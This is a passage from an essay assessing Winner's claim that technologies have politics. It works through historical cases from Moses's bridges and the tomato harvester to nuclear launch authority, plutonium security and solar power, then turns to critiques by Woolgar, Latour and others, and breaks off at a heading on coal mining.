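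The highways are also a better example because many people were responsible for them. *The Power Broker* encourages readers to see Moses's will in every detail of his projects. Ballon and Jackson (2015), in *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, describe a man who cultivated an image of limitless power but fought other officials, appeased private partners and often had to trim his plans. History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead*, an extract from an article in The Baffler, argues that treating Moses as the one villain hides how ordinary his approach was among the planners and officials who routed highways through other cities.

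### McCormick's molding machines

The evidence of intention is stronger in Winner's next case. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic molding machines for the foundry of his Chicago factory, which made grain reapers. Until then, skilled molders had prepared the molds for the iron castings. Unskilled laborers could run the new machines, but the castings were worse and cost more, and the company abandoned the machines after three years.

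This was a bad investment by the usual standards. But the labor historian Robert Ozanne, on whom Winner relies, found that McCormick was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders at the time. McCormick saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organized the union's local branch. By the time McCormick gave up the machines, the branch had been destroyed.

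McCormick's own words are good evidence of what he wanted, but the poor castings are weaker evidence than they seem. Kennedy (1911), in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry*, recalled that when he entered the trade in about 1884, nearly every specialty foundry had a story about a failed molding machine, which was often still rusting in the yard. Presumably not all of those owners were trying to break a union, and many just hoped to save money. McCormick may have wanted cheaper castings as well as a more obedient workforce. The Encyclopedia of Chicago describes his managers in these years as seeking closer control over production while coping with a severe recession, which fits both motives.

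The machines also probably did not break the union by themselves. McCormick hired non-union men, and the police protected them. On May 3, 1886, according to the next day's Chicago Herald, a speaker on a freight car urged a crowd that included molders to drive out the "scabs" and show McCormick that he couldn't keep such men at work. Strikers attacked the non-union workers as they left the plant that day, and the police responded brutally. The protest meeting in Haymarket Square followed the next night. Winner himself says that nobody can understand the machines apart from these events.

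The design still contributed something. McCormick needed the machine only during his fight with the trained molders. Because laborers could run it, he could keep casting iron in that time, though the castings were worse. A machine that only trained molders could operate would have been useless for getting rid of them.

Kennedy tells a story that suggests even a failed machine could help an owner. A molder challenged a molding machine to a race and won. But he had shown how fast a man could work, and the owner could now hold the molders to that quicker pace.

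### The tomato harvester

Winner chose his third long example because nobody seems to have meant any harm. Researchers at the University of California began work in the late 1940s on a machine that could harvest a row of tomatoes in one pass. Pickers had gone through each field three or four times, leaving unripe fruit for later. The machine cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and loads it into containers that hold up to twenty-five tons. Because it was rough on the fruit, breeders developed tougher tomatoes, which didn't taste as good.

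The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which Winner says made it compatible only with very large-scale growing. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the crop grew. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanization. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the inventors had not meant to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a long-standing pattern in which public agricultural colleges did research that suited large farming companies. He compares this pattern to a stacked deck because it favored some people whether or not anyone intended it to.

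His account leaves out a political decision made in the middle of those years. In December 1964, the United States ended the Bracero program, under which growers had hired large numbers of Mexican workers on short contracts, many of them for the tomato harvest. Machines picked less than a twentieth of California's canning tomatoes that year and almost all of them four years later. The harvester existed before the program ended, so its invention alone doesn't explain why growers bought it when they did.

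In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), the economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had employed many braceros with states that had employed few or none. They found that farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, although supporters of ending the bracero program had expected wages to rise once the Mexican workers left. Growers in those states seem to have adopted machines where suitable ones existed and grown less of some crops where they didn't.

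This weakens the claim that the harvester eliminated 32,000 jobs. Without either the machine or the braceros, growers might have had to pay local pickers more, but they might also have planted fewer tomatoes, in which case some of the jobs would have disappeared anyway. The fall in the number of growers is easier to connect with the machine, since a small grower couldn't spread $50,000 over enough tomatoes to make it worthwhile. But "compatible only" still seems too strong. Many grain farmers hire a contractor with a combine instead of buying their own, and tomato growers could have shared harvesters in a similar way. In Winner's terms, the harvester strongly suited large farms but did not require them.

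Winner notes that the later addition of electronic sorters changed the tomato harvester's effect on wealth and power in California farming. On earlier models, workers rode on the machine and sorted the tomatoes by hand, so growers who had mechanized still needed a crew.

In 1979 lawyers from California Rural Legal Assistance sued the university on behalf of farm workers and others. They argued that it was spending public money on research that helped a few private businesses at the expense of workers, small farmers and consumers. The university answered that their argument would end all research with any practical use. In 1987 a trial judge ordered the university to set up a process to ensure that it gave due consideration to small family farms when using certain federal research money. A California appeals court overturned the order in 1989. The order had come too late to affect the switch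 to machines, which most of the growers had made more than twenty years earlier.

### Exclusion that nobody intended

The harvester's inventors knew they were replacing pickers, but Winner also considers designs whose makers probably gave no thought to the people they harmed. During the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out that they couldn't use many buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures, and that this kept them out of much of public life. Winner attributes these designs more to long neglect than to anyone's intention.

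This example is less dramatic than the bridges, but the evidence for it is much better. Anyone can check whether a person in a wheelchair can board a bus with three steps at the door. There is little doubt that the steps are responsible, because the same person can board a bus with a lift. Engineers have since redesigned many of these things, which shows that other designs were possible. The claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it doesn't require Shapiro's testimony or McCormick's letters.

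Inaccessible buildings fit awkwardly with Winner's description of a design as a way of settling an issue. When an architect put a flight of steps in front of a courthouse, hardly anyone in power thought there was a dispute about disabled people to settle. The steps kept the question from coming up, because the officials who might change the building were less likely to see people there who couldn't get in. Access became a public issue when disabled people organized. In 1990 Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which set requirements for new buildings and buses.

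A step excludes a wheelchair user whether the architect was malicious or thoughtless. Likewise, Moses's low bridges stopped the same buses even if Shapiro's memory was wrong and the bridges were low only to save money. Intention still matters when people decide whom to blame, and it can help a historian explain why a design took the form it did.

### Why technologies resemble laws

Winner concludes from these cases that new technologies are like "legislative acts or political foundings", because they too set up a framework for public life that can last for generations. People first decide whether to have a technology at all, as when a state approves a power line, and then decide on its features, such as the line's route and the design of its towers. He thinks people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because their choices later become fixed in equipment,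 investment and habit.

Shapiro told Caro that Moses understood this. Legislation could be changed, Shapiro said, but "You can't change a bridge after it's up." Engineers often do replace bridges, but the work is expensive and closes the road, and the people who would benefit from a higher bridge may have little influence over the budget. A legislature can repeal a bus ban with a single vote, although getting that vote may take years.

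The investments and habits that grow up around a technology can be harder to undo than the technology itself. Ein Habar describes how the interstates made it practical for people to live in suburbs and shop in malls, which left them dependent on cars and took tax revenue away from the cities. Removing a highway doesn't bring back the old neighborhood. When New Haven, Connecticut, removed an expressway, the project focused on attracting businesses with tax cuts. He writes that it did almost nothing for local residents and mainly brought more commuters' cars into the city. He warns that removal can displace the same communities again, because rents rise once the road is gone.

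The comparison with laws has limits. The physical object is not always the part that lasts. McCormick's machines were gone after three years, but the union branch didn't return when the old equipment did. The ban on commercial vehicles, which is only a rule, has outlived the carriages it was meant to protect. A low bridge also works without the police and courts that a law needs, but officials can't exempt an ambulance that is too tall, as they could under a law.

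People who want a lasting result often use both law and design. Ein Habar cites Caro's account of how Moses benefited from the word "parkway". New York's highway law gave county supervisors a veto over where highways went, but it was written before parkways existed and didn't mention them, so local officials had no say over where parkways went. On the Southern State Parkway, this gap helped Moses get the road built, a traffic rule kept buses off it, and the bridges would have kept buses off even if the rule had changed.

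Legislators also normally publish and debate a bill before they pass it, while few people hear about the clearance of an overpass until it is built. Winner thinks citizens should examine such designs as carefully as they examine laws. This is difficult in practice because, as the British writer David Collingridge argued in 1980, a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more it has become hard to change. The researchers who started work on the tomato harvester in the 1940s could hardly have known that the Bracero program would end in 1964, or what growers would do when it did.

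## The view that some technologies require authority

People who adopt what Winner calls an inherently political technology seem to adopt a form of rule along with it, whereas New York could have built its bridges higher. Winner asks why some devices almost always come with a particular way of organizing power. The device may leave people no practical alternative, or a government or ruling class may have imposed the arrangement for its own purposes. Both can be true of the same factory, which makes it hard to test whether the technology itself requires the arrangement.

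### Engels on the mill, the railway and the ship

The classic argument that machines themselves require authority comes from Engels's *On Authority*, a short 1872 essay against socialists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. Engels defines authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, which presupposes that somebody is subordinate. He points out that industry keeps replacing individual work with joint work, which needs organization, and asks whether people can have organization without authority. To rule out capitalism as the explanation, he supposes that a revolution has already happened and the workers own the land and the machines.

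His first example is a cotton mill. Cotton goes through at least six operations before it becomes thread, mostly in different rooms. An engineer looks after the steam engine, mechanics make repairs, and laborers carry the cotton from room to room. They all have to start and stop when the engine does, so they must first agree on the hours and then keep to them without exception. Other questions come up all day, such as how to distribute materials. Engels says a delegate in charge of each branch of the work can settle these, or a majority vote if possible, but that either way individuals have to give up their own will.

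He argues that people must cooperate at precisely fixed hours on a railway to prevent accidents. One "dominant will" therefore has to settle the details, though it can belong to a committee that carries out the majority's decisions. He also asks what would happen to the first train if the staff lost their authority over the passengers. His strictest case is a ship in danger at sea, where everyone's life depends on instant and absolute obedience to one person.

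In Engels's examples, then, only the ship needs a single commander, and only in moments of danger. The workers could run the mill by voting. Winner leaves this out of his summary and says that the workers must submit to the people in charge of the factory, which makes Engels sound more like a defender of bosses than he was.

But Engels's definition of authority includes majority votes, which makes his conclusion less interesting. A worker who loses a vote about the lunch hour is under authority in this sense, so someone who wanted to abolish bosses could accept everything Engels says about the mill. His opponents told him that railway workers would give their delegates a commission, not authority, and he mocked them for thinking that changing a thing's name changed the thing. I think they had a better point than he allowed, since workers can remove a delegate who abuses a commission, but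 mill hands in 1872 could not remove the owner.

Engels also writes of "the authority of the steam", which can't be authority in his own sense, because steam has no will. Steam did give people a reason to keep common hours, since running a large engine for a few workers was wasteful. Electric motors later let factories start and stop machines separately, so some of the discipline he described came from the steam engine rather than from spinning cotton. The workers would still have had to coordinate, because each room depended on the previous room's output.

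Near the end he is more moderate, saying he could come to an understanding with anyone who only wanted to limit authority to what production makes inevitable. That leaves open how much authority is inevitable for any particular machine, and the amount is different in each of his three examples.

### Marx on machines and the division of labor

Winner sees a conflict between Engels's essay and *Capital Volume One*, which Engels's closest collaborator, Marx, had published five years earlier. Marx argued that machinery would dissolve the old division of labor, under which each worker spent a lifetime on one small operation. Handicrafts changed slowly enough to allow this, but modern industry keeps changing its methods and what workers have to do, so it needs people who can move from one kind of work to another. Marx thought this would eventually replace the worker who knew a single task with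 a "fully developed individual", and he saw the first signs in technical schools and in laws that combined factory work with lessons.

He knew factories did not look like this. His example is the London printing trade, where apprentices had once progressed from easy to difficult work until they were trained printers who could read and write. The printing machine needed one adult to tend it and two to four boys, mostly aged 11 to 17, to lay sheets of paper under it and take them away. The boys worked 14 to 16 hours a day for several days a week, and sometimes 36 hours with two hours' rest. Many couldn't read. They lost the job at about 17, when they were too old for it, and had learned nothing they could use elsewhere.

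Marx blames capitalism for this, and says that it reproduces the old division of labor in a worse form even though the technology works against that division. The claim is hard to check because it treats any broadening of people's work by machines as an effect of machinery and any narrowing as an effect of capitalism. A fair test would compare similar machines under different owners or managers, and some workplaces have run the same machines in very different ways.

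Marx and Engels disagree less than they seem to, because in these passages Marx is writing about who does which task, while Engels is writing about who makes decisions. Workers could change jobs every month and still have to obey a timetable. Elsewhere in the same book, Marx says that large-scale cooperative work needs someone to direct it, as an orchestra needs a conductor. Still, Engels thought large-scale industry would tend to enlarge the scope of authority, whereas Marx thought it would give workers wider abilities. If Marx was right, workers might need less supervision.

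### Chandler's railroads

The business historian Alfred Chandler made a similar argument about managers in *The Visible Hand* (1977). Richard John explains in *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents* that Chandler surveyed every American industrial company with more than $20 million in assets in 1917. The companies clustered in a few industries, such as oil refining and steel, while smaller firms continued to make textiles and shoes. Chandler thought the main reason was technological. Large firms did well where machines could produce goods in great volume, provided that managers coordinated the flow from supplier to customer.

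Engels's example was a cotton mill, and textiles are among the industries on this list that did not need layers of managers. A mill may still need discipline on the shop floor, so even if both men are right, they have identified different kinds of authority.

Railroads were Chandler's first and clearest case. Trains ran in both directions on a single track, over distances that no one person could supervise. In 1841 two passenger trains collided head-on on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts, killing two people, and the company responded by setting out who was responsible for what. Railroads also had to maintain track, bridges, locomotives and stations across hundreds of miles. Chandler concluded that this required managers in each region and executives above them, and that the traditional family firm could not do it. He says the railroads were the first to organize themselves in this way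 "because they had to be", as quoted in FutureBlind's *Book Notes*.

Local managers could make decisions within a railroad's hierarchy. In 1855 Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, drew what historians generally regard as the first formal organizational chart. The telegraph had given the company more information about trouble down the line than it knew how to use, and nobody was sure who should act on it. According to Slate's *The First Modern Organizational Chart Is a Thing of Beauty* (2014), McCallum gave daily responsibility to the division superintendents, who sent reports to headquarters, which coordinated the whole. He chose this arrangement even though better communication could have let him run everything from the center.

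Chandler's evidence shows that railroads needed more than a family firm, but not that they needed managers whom, as John puts it, neither investors nor voters could hold to account. A railroad could have a timetable, divisional superintendents and strict signaling rules while its employees or passengers elected the board. Chandler mostly compares managed firms with small traditional ones, so he says little about this possibility.

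Chandler also answered people who thought that businesses adopt machines to control workers. He granted that some did, but held that only firms that used new technology to become more efficient stayed powerful for long. On this view, McCormick's molding machines were a passing episode. But survival is weak evidence of efficiency if a hierarchy can keep itself going by other means. According to David Landes's *Alfred Chandler*, one of Chandler's own propositions was that a successful managerial hierarchy becomes a source of its own permanence and power.

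Other historians give politics a larger role. In *Alternative Tracks*, Gerald Berk argues that collective choices and the state, along with efficiency, shaped how centralized American railroads became. Dobbin (1995), in *Railroads*, points out that the industry's mileage and traffic grew gradually, while its structure changed abruptly several times, after major shifts in public policy. If technology were the main cause, we would expect structure to have followed growth more closely. By the 1980s, according to Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin, smaller and more specialized rivals were often outperforming the kind of company Chandler described, even in its main business.

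Railroads probably required a clear chain of responsibility for moving trains. The large centralized corporation suited them well in the circumstances of nineteenth-century America, but this is a weaker claim, of compatibility rather than requirement.

### Who can order a nuclear launch

Winner's best example is the atom bomb. He writes that as long as it exists, it is so lethal that it must be controlled by a "centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command" closed to anything that might make it unpredictable. He considers this true under any form of government.

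This reasoning is stronger for nuclear weapons than for a mill. If a mill's workers make a bad decision, they lose some thread and can decide differently the next day. One person who wrongly fires a nuclear weapon may kill hundreds of thousands of people and start a war in which many more die, and nobody can undo the launch. It is therefore reasonable to keep out strangers, forbid crews to act on their own judgment, and strictly limit who can give the order.

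*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes a conflict in the control of nuclear weapons that the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons always to launch when the right person gives the order, even after a surprise attack, and never to launch otherwise. A state that worries most about "always" will accept looser controls and may give more people the means to fire, while one that worries most about "never" will add locks, codes and people who must agree to a launch.

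The usual precaution is the two-person rule. Two people may have to turn keys or enter codes at the same time, or the law may require a second official to verify each step. The rule can also take the form of two chains of command, for instance one for the launchers and another for the warheads. Each person's power then depends on somebody else's cooperation, so the bomb's lethality is a reason to divide power as well as to concentrate it.

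States have made quite different arrangements at the top. The table combines Lewis and Tertrais on the United States with Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* on France, Russia and China, Euronews (2017) on India and Pakistan, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* on Britain. Most of these accounts date from around 2017, and governments keep many of the details secret.

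| State | Who can order the use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| United States | The president alone |
| France | The president alone |
| Russia | The president, defense minister and chief of the general staff all have codes; it is unclear whether all three must agree |
| China | The Central Military Commission, or perhaps only its chair |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister, who has the final say |
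| Pakistan | A command body chaired by the prime minister |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister, who is expected to decide with others |

War on the Rocks notes that countries with a powerful elected president tend to treat the decision to use nuclear weapons as one person's, while those with a prime minister tend to expect a collective decision, even where the law would let the prime minister act alone. This suggests that a country's political habits can shape who controls the bomb at the top. Russia gives codes to three officials, which it would have no reason to do if the bomb's lethality required a single decision-maker.

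Lewis and Tertrais describe the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike as resting on tradition, "if not by right". Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen in 1973 that he could pick up the telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Former officials disagree, however, about how the order would travel. One testified in 2017 that it goes through the secretary of defense. William Perry, who held that post, says it can bypass the secretary, who has no authority to stop it anyway. Officers further down could physically delay or refuse an order, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says they would have no legal basis for doing so.

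Critics have proposed requiring Congress to declare war before a president can order a first strike. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with a plan to retaliate within minutes, but a country considering using nuclear weapons first has time to ask its legislature. The dispute is still going on, and during the war in Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* of the danger of leaving the choice to one man.

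How much time leaders have depends partly on policy. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, so the commission would have time to deliberate before any launch. Some analysts have since concluded that China now keeps a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. If so, China has shortened the time for deliberation by changing how it deploys the same kind of weapon.

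States also differ in who can physically fire nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish this ability from legal authority, which is normally held much higher up. They list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to lock weapons with codes, but not Britain. British submarine crews can launch without a code from London, and each captain carries a sealed letter from the prime minister saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him. These two arrangements are undemocratic but not fully centralized.

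In all these systems, crews have no vote, and everyone below the top must obey authorized orders and must not act without them. I know of no plausible way to keep a nuclear arsenal without these rules. Winner is right about this, but he goes too far if by "centralized" he means that one leader must decide alone, or that the center must hold all the means of firing.

The bomb is also compatible with many kinds of government outside the armed forces, since both democracies and dictatorships have it. Winner doesn't dispute this, but he warns that democracies have to keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of political life, which is a claim about external conditions.

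### Plutonium and civil liberties

Ayres (1975) made one such prediction in *Policing Plutonium*, a Harvard law review article. He argued that a new way of fueling reactors would erode the freedoms of people who had nothing to do with nuclear power. Winner relies on him heavily.

Reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. At the time, American power companies left it mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief would have needed massive lead containers to carry it. The Atomic Energy Commission was considering whether to let companies recycle the plutonium, which meant separating it from the waste and using it as fuel. A small group could carry separated plutonium and work on it without heavy shielding. Recycling would also create more chances for theft, because companies would transport the plutonium to fuel factories and store it at reactors.

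Ayres thought ordinary bookkeeping couldn't prevent this, because the commission tolerated an error of 0.5 percent in its plutonium accounts. An employee could stay within that error by taking a little at a time, and eventually have enough for a bomb. Officials would therefore want to know a great deal about employees. Congress had already let the commission investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers. Managers at the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma made workers take lie detector tests with questions about whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had slept with a colleague. They demoted workers who refused.

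The government would also look for thieves outside the industry. A report to the commission had recommended infiltrating suspect groups, and Ayres doubted that judges would resist wiretaps, since they had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. If somebody stole plutonium, he expected the government to search whole neighborhoods and possibly impose curfews and martial law. Over time, he expected pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive and to build a powerful central authority. Environmental Action's *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974) had already argued that the country couldn't have both plutonium recycling and civil liberties.

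The United States never fully tested this, because President Ford paused commercial recycling in 1976 and President Carter extended the halt. The best available evidence comes from France, Britain and Japan, which went ahead with separating plutonium from civilian fuel.

France has gone furthest. Its plant at La Hague in Normandy separates the plutonium, armed convoys take it about a thousand kilometers to a fuel factory in the south, and more than twenty reactors have had permission to burn the fuel made there. In 2003, after Greenpeace activists stopped a plutonium truck on the road, the government made details about the transport and protection of nuclear materials an official secret. Britain separated plutonium at Sellafield until 2022 and stored most of it, which left it with the world's largest civilian stockpile, guarded by a special armed police force. A 1976 law let that force carry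 guns and pursue thieves away from nuclear sites, and its officers now have powers within five kilometers of the sites they protect. Both countries vet nuclear workers.

Japan is a useful comparison because it has no nuclear weapons secrets that might explain its security measures. It had most of its fuel reprocessed in France and Britain but also ran its own smaller plant. For decades it took fewer security measures than Ayres would have expected. Private guards at nuclear sites carried no guns, and the government didn't require formal background checks on workers until the 2010s. Armed police began guarding nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. A secrecy law passed in 2013 can cover measures to protect nuclear plants from terrorists, but it also covers defense, diplomacy and espionage.

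Ayres was right about vetting, armed guards and secrecy, but wrong to expect that courts would give way and that a central authority would escape ordinary checks. All three countries still hold competitive elections and have changed governments many times. In 2016 a Japanese district court ordered two reactors at Takahama to stay shut, although one had just started running on fuel that contained plutonium. A higher court reversed the order a year later, but the district court had not been too frightened to rule against the industry. Hayes's claim that safe reliance on nuclear power might need a totalitarian state has held up even less well, since France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors without being totalitarian.

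Ayres's most alarming predictions, about searches and martial law, remain untested, because nobody is known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb from any of these programs. Supporters of recycling can argue that moderate security is therefore enough, and critics can reply that the three countries have been lucky and that a single theft would prove Ayres right within days. I don't think fifty years without such a theft can settle the disagreement, but they count against his view that only very intrusive measures would seem adequate.

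Plutonium also doesn't explain all the surveillance around nuclear power. The United States didn't recycle it, yet Diamond (1981) describes American rules for nuclear sites that included physical barriers, surveillance, alarms and deadly force when necessary. In the mid-1970s, according to newspaper reports cited by the radical paper Fifth Estate, a police spy unit in Baltimore kept files on many kinds of citizens' groups, including opponents of a nearby nuclear plant. The unit also watched black officials and people protesting about electricity prices, so the police seem to have been interested in dissent generally.

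Ayres himself gives a reason to think that plutonium's political effects depend partly on design. He suggested mixing it with highly radioactive material to make it harder to steal, or building the reactors and fuel plants together so that it wouldn't have to be transported. He described these methods as more expensive but less threatening to civil liberties. Winner thought people who hoped to fix nuclear power's social effects through better design were "dead wrong". On the evidence so far, handling plutonium requires guards and some secrecy, but how much these intrude on other people's lives depends on the engineering and the law.

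### Solar power

Solar power is the usual example of a technology that suits local self-rule. Its advocates in the 1970s argued that building many small solar systems made much more technical sense than building a few enormous ones. Their political argument was that people could understand and control their own equipment, so communities could manage their own affairs. Robert Argue and two co-authors, whom Winner quotes, wrote in a 1978 Canadian guide that decentralized energy implied decentralizing communities and power.

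The technical argument has turned out to be half right. Solar panels, unlike nuclear reactors, are modular enough for a household to put ten on its roof. But a company can also put a million in a desert, and it will usually produce electricity more cheaply because it spends less on labor and equipment per panel. According to the Energy Information Administration, small systems, mostly on the roofs of homes and businesses, produced a little over a quarter of American solar electricity in 2024. Most of the rest came from large plants that sell power through the grid much as gas plants do.

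Small-scale solar power is widely used in some places. About a third of Australian houses have solar panels. In Pakistan, households and businesses imported huge numbers of cheap panels in 2024, mainly to escape high prices and power cuts, and with little planning by the state. This gave the owners some independence from a bad utility without making households equal, since it left fewer customers to pay for the grid, including many who were too poor to buy panels.

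Solar panel manufacturing is far more concentrated than ownership. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of making panels. In October 2025 the agency expected China's share of the main stages to stay above 90 percent through 2030. A village that owns its panels therefore still depends on distant factories when it wants more. But a panel supplier has less power over its customers than a gas supplier does, because installed panels keep producing electricity for decades without further deliveries. The inverters that convert the panels' current for household use are a greater worry, since many connect to the internet and their makers may be able to change their settings remotely.

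These figures support Winner's doubt that renewable energy was intrinsically democratic. He thought people might manage to "turn this silk purse into a sow's ear". The weaker claim still holds, because solar panels make local ownership possible for people who want it and can pay. How many people will own them depends heavily on prices, loans and the rules for selling power to the grid.

### When necessity ends the argument

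Winner writes that, in many cases, calling a technology inherently political means that reasons of practical necessity have come to "eclipse other sorts of moral and political reasoning", such as appeals to liberty and equality. This complaint doesn't depend on whether any particular technology really requires authority.

The argument that a technology requires authority usually has two premises. One is that a system cannot run without a certain arrangement, such as strict management or secret files on employees. The other is that the system must keep running. People argue about the first premise and forget to defend the second. Engels does something like this when he says that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean abolishing industry and going back to the spinning wheel. He assumes that no one would accept this, and he doesn't consider a community that would give up some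 cloth production to gain some freedom.

The second premise becomes harder to question as time passes. Ayres thought Americans should weigh civil liberties before they allowed plutonium recycling, because afterward the case for infringing them would "seem compelling". By then there would be plutonium to steal, and a judge who protected a suspect's privacy might put a city at risk. Allowing the infringement could then be reasonable, even if the country had been foolish to allow recycling. Winner adds that people who object at this stage are likely to be dismissed as "dreamers and fools".

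He also notices that people will often alter their lives drastically to accommodate a new technology, yet resist similar changes proposed on political grounds. For example, a town may change its working hours to suit a new factory after refusing to change them when a reformer asked.

Claims of necessity deserve particular suspicion when the people making them benefit from the arrangement. After the Civil War, many American railroad managers resisted reforms to their operating practices. They said their methods were cheaper and suited American conditions, and that the alternatives would need costly new communications and dispatching facilities. Railroads were also slow to install air brakes and automatic couplers while thousands of their workers were being killed and injured. Congress required both devices in 1893, and the trains kept running.

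Winner probably exaggerates how decisive such arguments are. Austria finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters narrowly decided not to let it open. The plant had already cost a great deal, and supporters said the country needed the electricity, but voters still weighed those arguments against their other concerns.

Some claims that a technology requires authority are correct, and ignoring them because they sound authoritarian would be dangerous. Two trains can't safely travel in opposite directions on the same stretch of track at the same time, so somebody has to decide which one waits, even if the crews would rather decide for themselves. Whether this counts against railroads is a separate question.

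## The view that institutions decide the political result

Many sociologists and historians think that few machines require a particular kind of authority. If a machine did, the same kind of authority would be found wherever people used it. In their view, the same equipment can be used under strict supervision in one place and under self-government in another, depending on surrounding institutions such as owners, laws, professions and unions.

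Writers who hold something like this view mean different things by it. The British sociologist Steve Woolgar argues that a technology's effects are always open to rival interpretations. The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a thing has power only through its links with other things and people. Some political economists argue that ownership and finance decide the result. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

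### Woolgar and rival interpretations

In a 1991 article, Woolgar complained that stories like the one about Moses's bridges take a technology's effects for granted. In a passage that Joerges quotes, he wrote that each story "unproblematically nominates the outcome." Woolgar pointed out that people often dispute what a technology did, and whether the technology or something social was responsible. He thought scholars should study those disputes instead of picking one version and building a theory on it.

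Woolgar and his colleague Keith Grint applied this argument even to weapons. The computer scientist Rob Kling had objected that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with a dozen roses than with well-aimed bullets. Grint and Woolgar replied in 1992, in an article subtitled "What's Social about Being Shot?", that people have to establish even the effects of a bullet, and could in principle establish them differently.

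This is sound advice about evidence. Nobody has good figures on how the bridges affected who went to the beach, so confident statements about it do depend on a story. But doubt about an effect doesn't show that there was none. A soldier who has been shot is still dead even if two coroners disagree about which bullet killed him. Joerges points out that a bus too tall for one of the low bridges would have its roof torn open if it tried to pass underneath, and complains that Woolgar's followers discuss texts about bridges rather than the bridges themselves. Hutchby (2001) makes a similar objection in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*. He argues that artifacts constrain people as well as enable them, and supports this by reinterpreting some of the radical constructivists' own case studies.

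Woolgar's argument also does little to support the view that institutions decide the political result. A historian who says that a strong union, rather than a machine, determined who ran a workshop has also picked out an outcome, and Woolgar could ask the same questions about it. He and Geoff Cooper seem to accept this. Joerges quotes their remark that "technology does and does not have politics", which doesn't favor institutions over machines. They also applied the argument to Winner, calling his story of the bridges an artifact that he built to block arguments about interpretation.

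### Latour's back stairs

Latour paid much more attention to physical things. In a 1988 article he wrote that doors with automatic closers discriminate against very small people, very old people and anyone carrying packages. As Joerges explains, Latour thought the closer's power to discriminate depended on what else was connected to the door, not on the closer alone, so a millionaire with his arms full of boxes would have the same trouble as a furniture mover.

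Latour (2004), in *Which politics for which artifacts?*, gives a better example from the building in Paris where he lived. The architects included back stairs because bourgeois families didn't want to share a staircase with their servants. Students, whom the architects never had in mind, now live in the old maids' rooms and climb six stories by these steep, narrow stairs, while the apartment owners ride in a comfortable elevator inside a wide staircase. Latour concludes that designers have little control over the effects of their designs, and that their intentions are always hard to work out from the design.

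Latour also thinks Winner makes artifacts too passive. If a bridge only carries out somebody's racist plan, it contributes nothing of its own, and technology is neutral after all, which Winner wanted to deny. This may be a fair criticism of how Winner tells the story of the bridges, but it doesn't apply to his example of the tomato harvester, whose political effects nobody seems to have planned. Latour thinks that artifacts permit things as well as forbid them, and that their effects come to differ from the original plan. He would like something like an assembly to represent the people with a stake in a bridge, though he admits that nobody yet knows how to set one up.

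The staircase supports Latour's point about intentions better than it supports the idea that power lies only in links. Social change replaced the servants at the top of the house with students, so links do explain who has to climb. But whoever lives there has to climb because of how the house is built, and Latour says that undoing the arrangement would mean destroying the house "stone by stone".

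His general claim is also hard to test. If the same door had different effects in two buildings, he could say that the links were different, and if it had the same effects, he could say that the links were alike. This makes his approach useful for finding causes that other people have missed, but not for predicting what a new door will do.

### Ownership and finance

The political-economy version makes clearer predictions. Suppose a farmers' cooperative owns one dam and a distant company owns an identical one. If ownership decides the political result, the farmers near the first dam should have much more say over their water than the farmers near the second.

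Kean Birch, who studies the economics of technology at York University in Toronto, holds a milder view. In the conference paper *Do artefacts have political economy?*, Birch (2024) applies Winner's distinctions to economic arrangements. He argues that designers have built some artifacts, such as Moses's bridges, in ways that lock people into a particular political economy. Other artifacts, he says, are strongly or weakly compatible with a political economy. His example of strong compatibility is advertising technology, the software that tracks people online and sells their attention to advertisers, which he thinks has an inherent political economy, and his example of weak compatibility is artificial intelligence.

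Birch puts advertising software and AI in different categories, which he would have no reason to do if he thought ownership decided everything regardless of the technology. One weakness of his advertising example is that people created the software to sell advertising, so we would expect it to suit an economy in which companies buy advertisements.

The researcher danah boyd puts more weight on money and less on design. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) describes a paper she wrote with Janet Vertesi and two other colleagues. They try to separate the technical systems called AI from the economic and political project that sustains them, in which funders and developers work through networks of power and wealth that they try to preserve. Looking at this project is a sensible way to find the people responsible, but it doesn't establish that the same systems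 would have different effects if somebody else paid for them.

To find that out, researchers need cases where the equipment stays roughly the same and something else varies. Some of the best cases come from workplaces, so they concern Winner's internal conditions rather than the wider society.

### Two ways to work a coal face

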